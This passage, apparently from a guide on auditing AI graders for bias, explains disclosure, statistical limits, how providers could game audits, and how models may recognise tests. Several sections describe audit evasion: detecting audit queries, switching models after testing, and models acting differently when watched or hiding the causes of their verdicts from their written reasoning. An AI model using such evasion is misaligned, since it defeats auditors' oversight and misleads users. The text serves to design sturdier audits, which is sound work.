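The deployer decides what the grader reads, and this can matter more than the choice of grader. Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, had three models check claims with and without the source documents. They measured balanced accuracy, which averages the share of faulty claims a grader flags and the share of sound claims it passes, so guessing scores 0.5. The models scored 0.565 to 0.587 without the documents and 0.775 to 0.795 with them. An auditor who tested the best model without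 the documents would therefore have measured much lower accuracy than a deployer would get from the worst model with them.

A single sentence in the prompt can also change a grader's verdicts. In *Context Over Content*, Gupta, Nair and colleagues (2026) had three models label 1,520 chatbot responses as safe or unsafe, then added a sentence about the scores' consequences. On one set of subtly harmful responses, a DeepSeek model labelled 33.1% unsafe under a neutral prompt, but only 23.3% when the prompt said that high scores would put the evaluated model in front of millions of users. The DeepSeek model ran with some randomness, but a Qwen model at temperature zero also went from 38.7% to 32.7% when the prompt said that low scores would trigger retraining.

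The effect of a grader's errors also depends on what happens after the verdict. If the refund company's grader wrongly failed more transcripts in dialect, its reviewers would correct most of these errors, but they would never see any extra wrongful passes.

A pipeline can also enlarge a grader's bias. Suppose a moderation grader wrongly flags 4% of harmless posts in one dialect and 2% of other harmless posts, and a forum suspends anyone who gets three flags in 20 posts. If the errors are independent, then among users who post only harmless content, the forum will suspend about 4.4% of those who write in the dialect and 0.7% of the others. The suspension rates differ by a factor of about six, three times the gap in the grader's error rates.

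Even legal rules can leave the target of an audit unclear. Cen and Alur (2024) point out in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* that New York City's rules on bias audits of hiring tools don't specify whether to test the tool alone or the whole decision process.

To close the gap, the deployer has to disclose how it uses the grader. Guerra and colleagues recommend that any evaluation state what each grader saw. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, list deployment details that outside evaluators need, several of which apply to graders. A full list for a grader would include:

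| What the deployer discloses | Why the auditor needs it |
|---|---|
| The exact prompt, rubric and sample verdicts | One sentence can shift verdicts |
| Everything else the grader reads, such as policies, source documents and earlier scores | A grader can't check a transcript against a rule that isn't in its input |
| The model's exact name, host and settings | The same model can behave differently on another service |
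| Filters, thresholds and the action that follows each verdict | The same score can have different consequences |
| Which verdicts people review, and how often they overturn them for each group | Review can remove or enlarge a gap |
| A random sample of logged inputs and verdicts | The auditor can check a copy of the pipeline against the real one |

The auditor can send the logged inputs through the copy and compare its verdicts with the logged ones. If they differ more often than the noise floor would explain, either the copy is missing something or the grader has changed since. Without the deployer's help, the auditor can claim only that the model is biased under the prompts tested.

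### Inputs that nobody tested

Suppose the auditor picks 1,000 transcripts at random, people check every verdict, and they find no errors. The grader may still make errors at some low rate p. The chance of finding none in 1,000 independent tests is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰, and setting this to 5% gives the 95% upper bound:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/1000), or about 0.3%

If no test finds an error, the highest error rate the tests leave plausible is roughly 3 divided by the number of tests. For the refund company, an error rate of 0.3% would still mean 30 wrong verdicts in 10,000 transcripts a month. Ruling out an error rate above 1 in 100,000 would take about 300,000 tests without an error, and people would have to check them all.

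The bound applies only to inputs like those in the sample. If 20 of the 1,000 transcripts are in dialect, the upper bound for dialect transcripts is about 14%. The bound doesn't cover new kinds of complaint or customers who word their messages to fool the grader. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) reports that black-box tests have proved unreliable at finding backdoors (hidden triggers in a model) and inputs designed to make a system fail.

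The best available approach is to run two separate tests. The first estimates error rates from a random sample of the deployer's real traffic, with extra items from small groups. The second is a deliberate search for rare failures. In one method that Casper and colleagues describe, the auditor uses an open-weight model's internals to find inputs that break it, then tries those inputs on the closed model. Any failure found this way is real, but the search gives no error rate, and an unsuccessful search doesn't prove that there are no failures. Providers' bans on bypassing safety measures may also limit the search.

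### How a provider could pass an audit unfairly

A provider that recognises an audit could give the auditor better verdicts than it gives customers. Most of the theory concerns audits that compare how often a system gives two groups a favourable answer. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) calculates how few answers the provider would have to change to pass. With 400 queries split evenly between the groups, each answer moves its group's rate by half a percentage point, so a provider whose gap is 1 point over the limit can pass by changing two answers. By the same reasoning, hiding a 3-point gap in a test of 1,480 controlled pairs would take about 45 changes among 2,960 verdicts.

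More queries don't necessarily help an auditor detect manipulation. *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing* (Garcia Bourrée, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2023) proves that an auditor who has only the provider's answers can't detect manipulation that brings the results within the fairness limit. The proof assumes that the provider knows both the queries and the measure of fairness.

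An auditor might also hold labelled reference data and check that the answers are plausible as well as fair. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues, 2025) shows that a provider that knows this data can always choose answers that pass both checks. The result assumes the worst case for the auditor, in which the provider receives all the queries at once and recognises them.

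A provider could also answer honestly during the audit and then switch to a model that differs only on untested inputs. Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues (2024) prove in *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?* that, for classifiers flexible enough to fit any data, no choice of queries protects against this better than random sampling. Their proof assumes that the provider will give the same answers to repeated queries, so the auditor would need new test items to detect the switch.

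These assumptions fit announced audits by regulators better than an outsider's queries. A customer with an ordinary account doesn't have to tell the provider about the audit, and the requests arrive one at a time. But the provider can easily recognise a controlled pair if its two nearly identical texts arrive from one account within minutes.

### What has been shown to happen

The documented cases come from online platforms. Godinot and colleagues' 2026 paper recounts a 2025 Reuters report that Japanese regulators were searching Meta's public ad library for scam adverts. Meta reportedly tracked their search terms, ran the same searches repeatedly and deleted the scam adverts it found. The deletions were real, but they made the library look cleaner to the regulators than Meta's overall filtering justified.

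During the 2024 European elections, researchers found discrepancies between TikTok's official data interface and its public site, according to Garcia Bourrée and colleagues' 2023 paper. Such discrepancies can come from faults as well as deception.

None of these cases involved a grader, and Anthropic's short-lived plan to weaken some of Claude Fable 5's answers wasn't aimed at audits. An auditor with no evidence of manipulation should describe it as a possibility the audit couldn't rule out.

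### Partial checks on manipulation

The most practical check is to compare the auditor's verdicts with those that ordinary customers get. The 2023 paper by Garcia Bourrée and colleagues simulated this with a model that predicted people's incomes and was biased against women. The simulated provider changed 32% of its unfavourable answers about women, just enough to look fair. An auditor who checked 127 of the 750 queries against what ordinary customers saw had a 70% chance of detecting the changes.

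Smaller manipulations are much harder to detect. If a provider changed 45 of 2,960 verdicts, 127 random checks would include about two of them, which could easily be mistaken for noise. A deployer would do better to send all the pairs from its own account, mixed with its normal traffic, so that the auditor can compare the bias measured through each account. The auditor also has to measure the normal rate of mismatches independently, because the 2023 paper proves that a provider that supplies this figure can set it high enough to hide the manipulation.

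Another check uses canaries, test items whose honest answers the auditor already knows from another source. In the 400-query example, five canaries would catch a provider that changed two answers only about 2% of the time, if each canary had an 80% chance of going unrecognised. The 2026 paper by Godinot and colleagues proposes making the provider grade a larger pool, from which the auditor retrieves answers using a cryptographic method that hides from the provider which ones were chosen. With a pool of 2,000, their formula shows that changing about 220 answers would give the provider a 95% chance of passing, and five canaries would catch that 37% of the time. Fewer changes might be enough to pass, so the real protection is probably weaker. The method also needs the provider's cooperation, and if the grader is noisy, a changed answer to a canary doesn't prove manipulation.

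Keeping test items private until testing ends prevents the provider from preparing for them before the first request. The provider receives each item with that request and could store it, so an anchor set becomes easier to recognise each time the auditor sends it. The auditor can add new items each month and check whether the grader treats them like the old ones.

Signed logs would make comparisons between accounts more trustworthy. The provider would attach a digital signature to every reply, covering the input, verdict, model version and time, so nobody could alter the record unnoticed. Signatures would also help auditors who pool their results. *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* (2026) notes that existing proofs for joint audits show that the calculation is correct, but not that each auditor submitted the model's real answers.

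A signature still wouldn't prove which model produced a verdict. Cryptographic proofs can in principle show this without revealing the model, but they need the provider's cooperation and can require a lot of computing. Secure hardware is an alternative for those who trust its manufacturer.

### Models that recognise a test

A model may also behave differently under test without any action by the provider. Vohra and Ravikiran gave models identical job applications, and when asked, the models usually recognised that this was a fairness test. Charnock and colleagues report that Apollo Research, which evaluates AI models, was concerned that Claude Sonnet 4.5's low rates of deception might partly have reflected awareness of the test. Neither finding shows that a grader changed its verdicts because it recognised an audit.

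Reading a grader's reasoning may not reveal such an effect. Gupta and colleagues searched the DeepSeek model's reasoning in 4,560 judgements for any mention of the consequences described in the prompt. They found none, even though its verdicts had shifted. A keyword search can miss indirect references, and the experiment tested the effect of stated consequences, not the effect of the model recognising a test. The result still shows that a cause can affect verdicts without appearing in the written reasoning.

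The best precaution is to make the tests resemble ordinary work, as Vohra and Ravikiran did by varying the candidates' quality. The refund company's auditor could build pairs from real transcripts and send the two versions hours apart among ordinary ones, though the results would be slightly noisier. The auditor could also ask the model, in separate requests, what each text seems to be for, then check whether the bias differs between the texts it labels as tests and the rest.

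### Finding a bias without finding its cause

If an audit shows that a grader marks down dialect, the cause could be the training data, a hidden instruction, a safety filter or a general tendency to penalize unusual spelling. Queries can separate causes that the auditor can vary. When Kumar and colleagues added four kinds of information to a grader's input in different combinations, the source document accounted for the whole improvement in finding errors. Stating the requirements reduced false alarms the most, by 3.59 per error-free answer. But queries can't isolate a cause inside a model or a filter that the auditor can't switch off.

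Casper and colleagues argue that black-box access is insufficient, largely because an auditor who can't test the parts of a system separately can't tell which one to fix. Asking the model for its reasons doesn't solve the problem, because its explanations often don't match how it reached the answer. The provider may then train the model on the examples the auditor found but leave the underlying fault in place.

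An auditor with access to the model's internals can run other tests. Casper and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that might flatter users according to their politics. If a classifier couldn't identify a user's politics from the model's internal activity, that would be stronger evidence of fair treatment than any set of sample answers. The same test would rarely clear a grader of dialect bias, because a good language model's internal activity almost certainly reflects dialect. The auditor would have to alter the activity that reflects dialect and see whether the score changed. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that understanding large models in this way is still an open research problem.

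Cen and Alur argue that any audit needs at least black-box access. Queries give evidence about the actual system, while the same training data, code and design documents can produce models that behave very differently. Queries also reveal fewer trade secrets, and the same test works after the provider changes the model's design. An outside auditor can usually run queries without the provider's consent, or even its knowledge, while access to the internals nearly always depends on the provider.

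A provider that recognises an audit can make its system behave differently during it than in normal use, so Cen and Alur go too far when they say that black-box results are guaranteed to match how a system behaves in practice. They do accept that queries can't reveal developers' intentions and that some audits need more access, so the two positions are compatible. Queries are enough to show that a grader has a bias, but explaining the bias, or giving strong assurance that none exists, takes more than queries.

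### What deeper access would add

Charnock and colleagues define three access levels for outside evaluators who test models for dangerous capabilities. Adapted to a grader, they would add the following:

| Level | What the auditor gets beyond an ordinary account | What it adds for a grader |
|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Hidden instructions, the model's full reasoning, and the ability to switch filters off | Separates the effects of the instructions, the filters and the model |
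| AL2 | Log probabilities, control over sampling, filter responses, and the ability to train the model further | Detects smaller shifts with fewer queries, and shows which filter reacted to a text |
| AL3 | Internal activity, filter thresholds and detailed information about training data | Allows a guided search for texts that flip a verdict, and tests of possible causes inside the model |

Even AL1 gives evaluators more than an ordinary customer gets. It also gives them at least 20 business days, whereas some outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4.5 had less than a week before its release. Auditors with ordinary accounts can take longer if the model stays available.

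More access doesn't by itself show that the provider is honest. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, therefore define four assurance levels for audits of leading AI companies:

- **AAL-1** audits last weeks to a few months and rely heavily on the company's statements. For a grader, the auditor could test several versions and settings but couldn't rule out concealment.
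- **AAL-2** audits last months. The auditor repeats some of the company's own tests and checks that the audited model is the one customers use. This would connect a bias test to the live grader, but it still assumes that the company isn't actively deceiving the auditor.
- **AAL-3** audits last years, with full access to the models and continuous monitoring. The auditor could examine the causes of a bias and see changes to the grader as they happen.
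- **AAL-4** adds tamper-evident logs, hardware checks and unannounced inspections to detect deliberate deception. It would offer the strongest evidence that the provider gives auditors and customers the same grader.

Brundage and colleagues estimate, with much uncertainty, that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 and an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more. The top two levels could cost several million dollars a year, and neither was feasible as of January 2026. By comparison, the queries for the 1,480-pair bias test would cost about $220.

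Brundage and colleagues also warn that companies granting access can influence an assessment's timing, scope and publication. An auditor who plans to ask for deeper access should therefore finish the ordinary queries first, while the provider has no reason to expect an audit.

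## Publishing an audit that others can check

A provider has reason to dispute a damaging audit, and readers may wonder what the auditor stood to gain from it. Publishing enough material for a sceptical reader to test the result works better than promising to be fair, which can't remove either doubt.

### A plan fixed in advance

An auditor makes many choices that can create a false result, such as which feature to test and when to stop. A reader who sees one apparent bias can't tell how many other tests found nothing.

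Preregistration means fixing the plan before collecting data, which lets readers count the tests. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* calls it best practice. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, completed this guidance in July 2026. In the network's version of preregistration, researchers also review draft reports of the results before connecting the model.

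For the refund company's grader, the plan would name the features, the number of pairs, the main measure, the correction for multiple tests and the rule for handling malformed replies. The auditor would run the pilot first and say so in the plan. The auditor would also report any later departure from the plan and explain the reason for it. Sunkavalli's essay audit is easier to believe because it reports two preregistered predictions that failed.

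A public plan would warn the provider, but some registries let researchers keep a dated plan private until they publish. An auditor can also post only the plan's hash, a short code that software computes from a file and that changes if anyone alters a character. Neither method stops a dishonest auditor from registering several plans and revealing only the one that worked. Replication is a better protection against that.

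### Records and replication

The auditor should publish the code and every raw request and reply, with the time, the settings and the model name returned. The network's guidance also recommends labelling each log as a debugging, development or final run, so that readers can see which data the auditor used to adjust the test. The guidance mainly covers tests of what models can do. It doesn't cover how to interpret results or how to test the way models tend to behave, and a bias audit is closer to this second kind of test. Its advice on records applies equally well to bias audits.

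An auditor could invent a log, but this is riskier when the interface attaches identifiers to its replies, as some do. A provider that still has its records can look up those identifiers.

Null results need the same detail as positive ones, including the size of bias that the test could have missed.

A second team can check an audit at three levels. Rerunning the code on the saved replies checks only the calculations. Sending the grader the same pairs from another account tests whether it still behaves as reported, and writing new pairs from the same instructions tests whether the result depended on the original texts. The second team should have its own funding and has to finish before the provider retires the snapshot.

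A second test also needs enough pairs to detect the bias. If the bias is really 3 percentage points, a test with 1,480 pairs would miss it about one time in five, and a provider could present that miss as a refutation. Using about 1,980 pairs would reduce the chance of a miss to one in ten.

### Publishing the test items or keeping them private

Readers need the pairs to check that nothing else differs between the two versions. But a provider can train on published pairs and improve its results on them without fixing the wider bias. The network's guidance recommends keeping test questions or answers private to reduce this risk. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reports that its Canadian counterpart favours openness with "selective disclosure", to limit misuse and contamination of later tests.

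Split release is a reasonable compromise. The refund company's auditor prepares 3,200 pairs, drops the 240 that human readers don't accept, and divides the rest at random into two sets of 1,480. The auditor tests and publishes one set. The auditor keeps the other sealed and publishes only its hash, so anyone can later confirm that it hasn't changed. Because the split is random, the two sets should show similar bias on average.

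The auditor sends the sealed pairs only when the grader changes. The provider has then seen them, so a long-running audit needs several sealed batches. The auditor would need larger sets to show that a provider has fixed only the published pairs. If the gap disappeared on the published pairs but stayed at 3 points on the sealed ones, the auditor would need roughly 2,800 pairs in each set for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

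Real transcripts also contain customers' details. The auditor should replace names and account numbers before testing, so that the published texts are exactly the ones the grader scored.

### A one-page report

According to AISI, the network's members have not settled what evaluators should share or how flexible report templates should be. The template below covers what a reader needs to judge a single claim about a grader. The results in the last column are invented.

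| Item | What to report | The refund company's grader |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | One sentence, with its limits | Under this company's prompt, the grader fails more transcripts when the agent's closing summary is in prose than when it is in bullet points |
| Grader | Name, snapshot or alias, host and settings | Snapshot dated 15 June 2026, on the provider's own service, with default settings |
| Dates | Pilot, plan and tests | Pilot 17–23 August 2026, plan registered 31 August, tests 7–18 September |
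| Prompts | Full text, or a note of what is missing | The company's full prompt and rubric, attached |
| Access route | Whose account, and any special access | The auditor's own paid account, with no special access |
| Noise floor | Flip rate for identical requests | 6% within an hour and 8% between days, on mostly borderline transcripts |
| Effect | Counts in both directions, and the difference with its interval | Of 1,480 pairs, 148 failed only in prose and 104 only in bullet points, a gap of 3.0 points (95% interval 0.9 to 5.1) |
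| Other planned tests | Every result, including nulls | Customer's dialect: 0.6 points more fails (1.5 fewer to 2.7 more). Longer summary: 0.5 points fewer (2.6 fewer to 1.5 more) |
| Human reference | Who judged the items, and what they saw | Three people who know the refund rules read every pair without knowing which version was the original, and agreed that both deserved the same verdict |
| Funding and ties | Who paid, who could review the report, and any links to the provider or its rivals | The refund company paid a fixed fee in advance and could remove only customers' details. The team reports no jobs, consulting or job talks with the provider or its rivals in the past four years |
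| Provider's reply | Full text or a link, with the date | On 14 October the provider said it had reproduced the gap |
| Later changes | New versions and retests | New snapshot on 12 October. On the 1,480 sealed pairs, the gap was 0.7 points (−1.3 to 2.7) |

The noise floor is larger than the formatting effect, but that doesn't invalidate the claim, because random flips should go both ways about equally. The p-value for the formatting gap is about 0.006, below the strictest Holm limit for three tests, 0.017. The dialect test can't rule out a gap of 2.7 points, which would mean 54 extra fails a month if 2,000 of the company's monthly transcripts involved that dialect.

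### Who pays, who grants access and who reviews

The best-known standard for outside evaluators is AEF-1, from the AI Evaluator Forum, a network that the non-profit Transluce founded and chairs. Transluce's *Governance* page dates AEF-1 to 4 December 2025. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) summarises the standard as requiring at least the freedom to send open-ended queries, and ideally access to the model's internals. The evaluator also needs enough computing power and time, and control over the scope, the methods and the presentation of results.

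An auditor with a paid account can meet the minimum for access and has full control over the analysis, but the provider can close the account. Adan and colleagues studied 12 African evaluation projects and found that evaluators who designed the tests but didn't control the resources behind them had at most partial independence. They treat free credits from a provider as only partly under the evaluator's control, since the provider can withdraw them. When the queries for a bias test cost about $220, the auditor should pay for them rather than rely on free credits.

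AEF-1 also has rules on conflicts of interest. One condition is that the provider "did not exercise organizational or financial control over the evaluator". Evaluators must disclose potential conflicts, and the checklist includes an item on whether anyone on the evaluation also works for the provider or a direct competitor.

Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, argued on 28 November that the Forum's twelve members have close ties to the AI industry through their funders and staff. People involved in the project replied by pointing to AEF-1. On 3 December, Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, answered that the standard has serious loopholes:

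- The employment question misses people who recently left a company, consulted for it or have a job offer from it. The journal *PNAS*, by contrast, asks about the previous 48 months.
- A competitor's stake in an evaluator has to be disclosed, but the standard doesn't expressly forbid a competitor to control one.
- The rules are too weak on family, friends and colleagues.
- An evaluator may soften a report to keep access for the next one.
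- Donors may have undisclosed stakes in AI companies.

The first point is the most convincing. METR, a non-profit evaluator, assessed Anthropic in November 2026 while one of its evaluators was discussing a job with the company, and correctly answered "No" to the question about simultaneous employment. Bak-Coleman's evidence comes from METR's own public disclosures, but the checklist question didn't cover job discussions. The example for the second point is weaker. OpenAI chose the company Goodfire as an assessor, and Anthropic had invested in Goodfire in 2025. Bak-Coleman acknowledges that it is unclear from the announcements whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire.

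The AI Evaluator Forum had already addressed part of the problem of future access in an open letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), published on 18 September. For evaluators who work inside AI companies, the letter calls for protection from retaliation, funding that continues after unflattering findings, and payment that doesn't depend on the findings. It would allow companies to make only temporary redactions, for specific reasons such as privacy and security. These requests aren't binding, and the Forum says that far more work is needed.

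Anthropic's arrangement with METR shows how much independence a company will offer when it grants access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) announced that the company was giving a METR team access like an employee's. A Ukrainian news report, Сизов's *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (2026), quotes the terms. Anthropic can't veto publication, but it can require redactions in narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data and model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it considers a redaction justified.

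A week later, Aswad (2026), in *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*, questioned whether Anthropic's approach would create meaningful oversight. One reason for doubt is that Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate it. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reports that the company itself says pooled or government funding would be better. The Federation of American Scientists, in *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026), proposes an independent body to accredit and fund evaluators. Another reason is that few outsiders could repeat a test that depends on an Anthropic laptop, whereas anyone with $220 could repeat the refund company's test. Irene Solaiman, head of policy at the AI company Hugging Face, said that expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR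 Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

An outside auditor should disclose more than AEF-1 requires. The disclosure should cover the past four years and include discussions about jobs, close relatives' interests, free credits and money from the provider's rivals. The provider and the deployer may correct facts and protect customers' privacy before publication, but neither should be able to change the conclusions.

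### Notice to the provider

Telling the provider before publication gives it a chance to find a mistake in the test and to start fixing the grader. The auditor should finish collecting data first, then send the report, the code and the set of pairs to be published, but not the sealed set.

Security researchers usually set a deadline for publishing a flaw they have reported. The CERT Coordination Center, which handles reports of software flaws, publishes after 45 days by default, and Google's Project Zero after 90. The wait protects users, because criminals could exploit an unpatched flaw as soon as they read about it. A formatting bias gives criminals little to exploit, and the grader's users don't know about it until the audit is published. Thirty days is probably enough for a provider to rerun 2,960 requests and write a reply. But if the audit finds a phrase that reliably gets bad work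 past the grader, a 90-day wait makes sense, and the auditor may want to withhold the exact wording even afterwards.

The deployer should hear about the findings no later than the provider, because the deployer can often act immediately. The refund company, for example, could use software to put every closing summary into the same format before grading. It would then need to check that the grader still catches as many violations as before.

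In the example, the auditor gives notice on 28 September and sets publication for 28 October. The provider releases a new snapshot on 12 October, and the company switches to it. The auditor should still publish on time, because the old grader's verdicts affected real customers. The report should state which version had the bias. The auditor also runs the sealed pairs through the new version. The daily change test should continue through the waiting period so that the auditor has a chance of noticing any change the provider doesn't announce.

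In the retest, the gap fell by 2.3 points to 0.7. The margin of error on that change is 2.9 points, so the fall could be chance, and the data don't support a claim that the provider fixed the bias. Showing that any remaining gap is smaller than 1 point would take about 13,400 pairs and cost about $2,000.

The record should separate what the provider says it changed from what the auditor has confirmed. Each entry needs a date, a version and a result, and new entries should never replace old ones. If the provider retires the old version before anyone can compare it with the new one, the entry should say that the fix can no longer be verified.

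### A flaw with no single patch

According to Princeton CITP, a university centre for technology policy, speakers at an October 2024 workshop pointed out that software security had reporting channels, legal protections and paid rewards for finding flaws, but general-purpose AI did not yet have them. Auditors of graders could benefit from all three. The follow-up to Gender Shades suggests that naming a company may also encourage it to act.

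The later steps fit less well. A typical software flaw is a mistake in particular lines of code. One input can demonstrate it, and after a patch the same input should no longer trigger it. A grader's bias is a difference in rates over many inputs, so no single transcript can prove that the bias exists or is gone. Retraining the model may reduce one bias while making the grader harsher or worse at catching violations.

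A bias report should therefore resemble a safety notice that stays open. It would list the affected versions and prompts, the size of the gap, the workarounds and the latest retest. The refund company's report would stay open after the new snapshot, listing the reformatting of summaries as a workaround and the provider's fix as unconfirmed.
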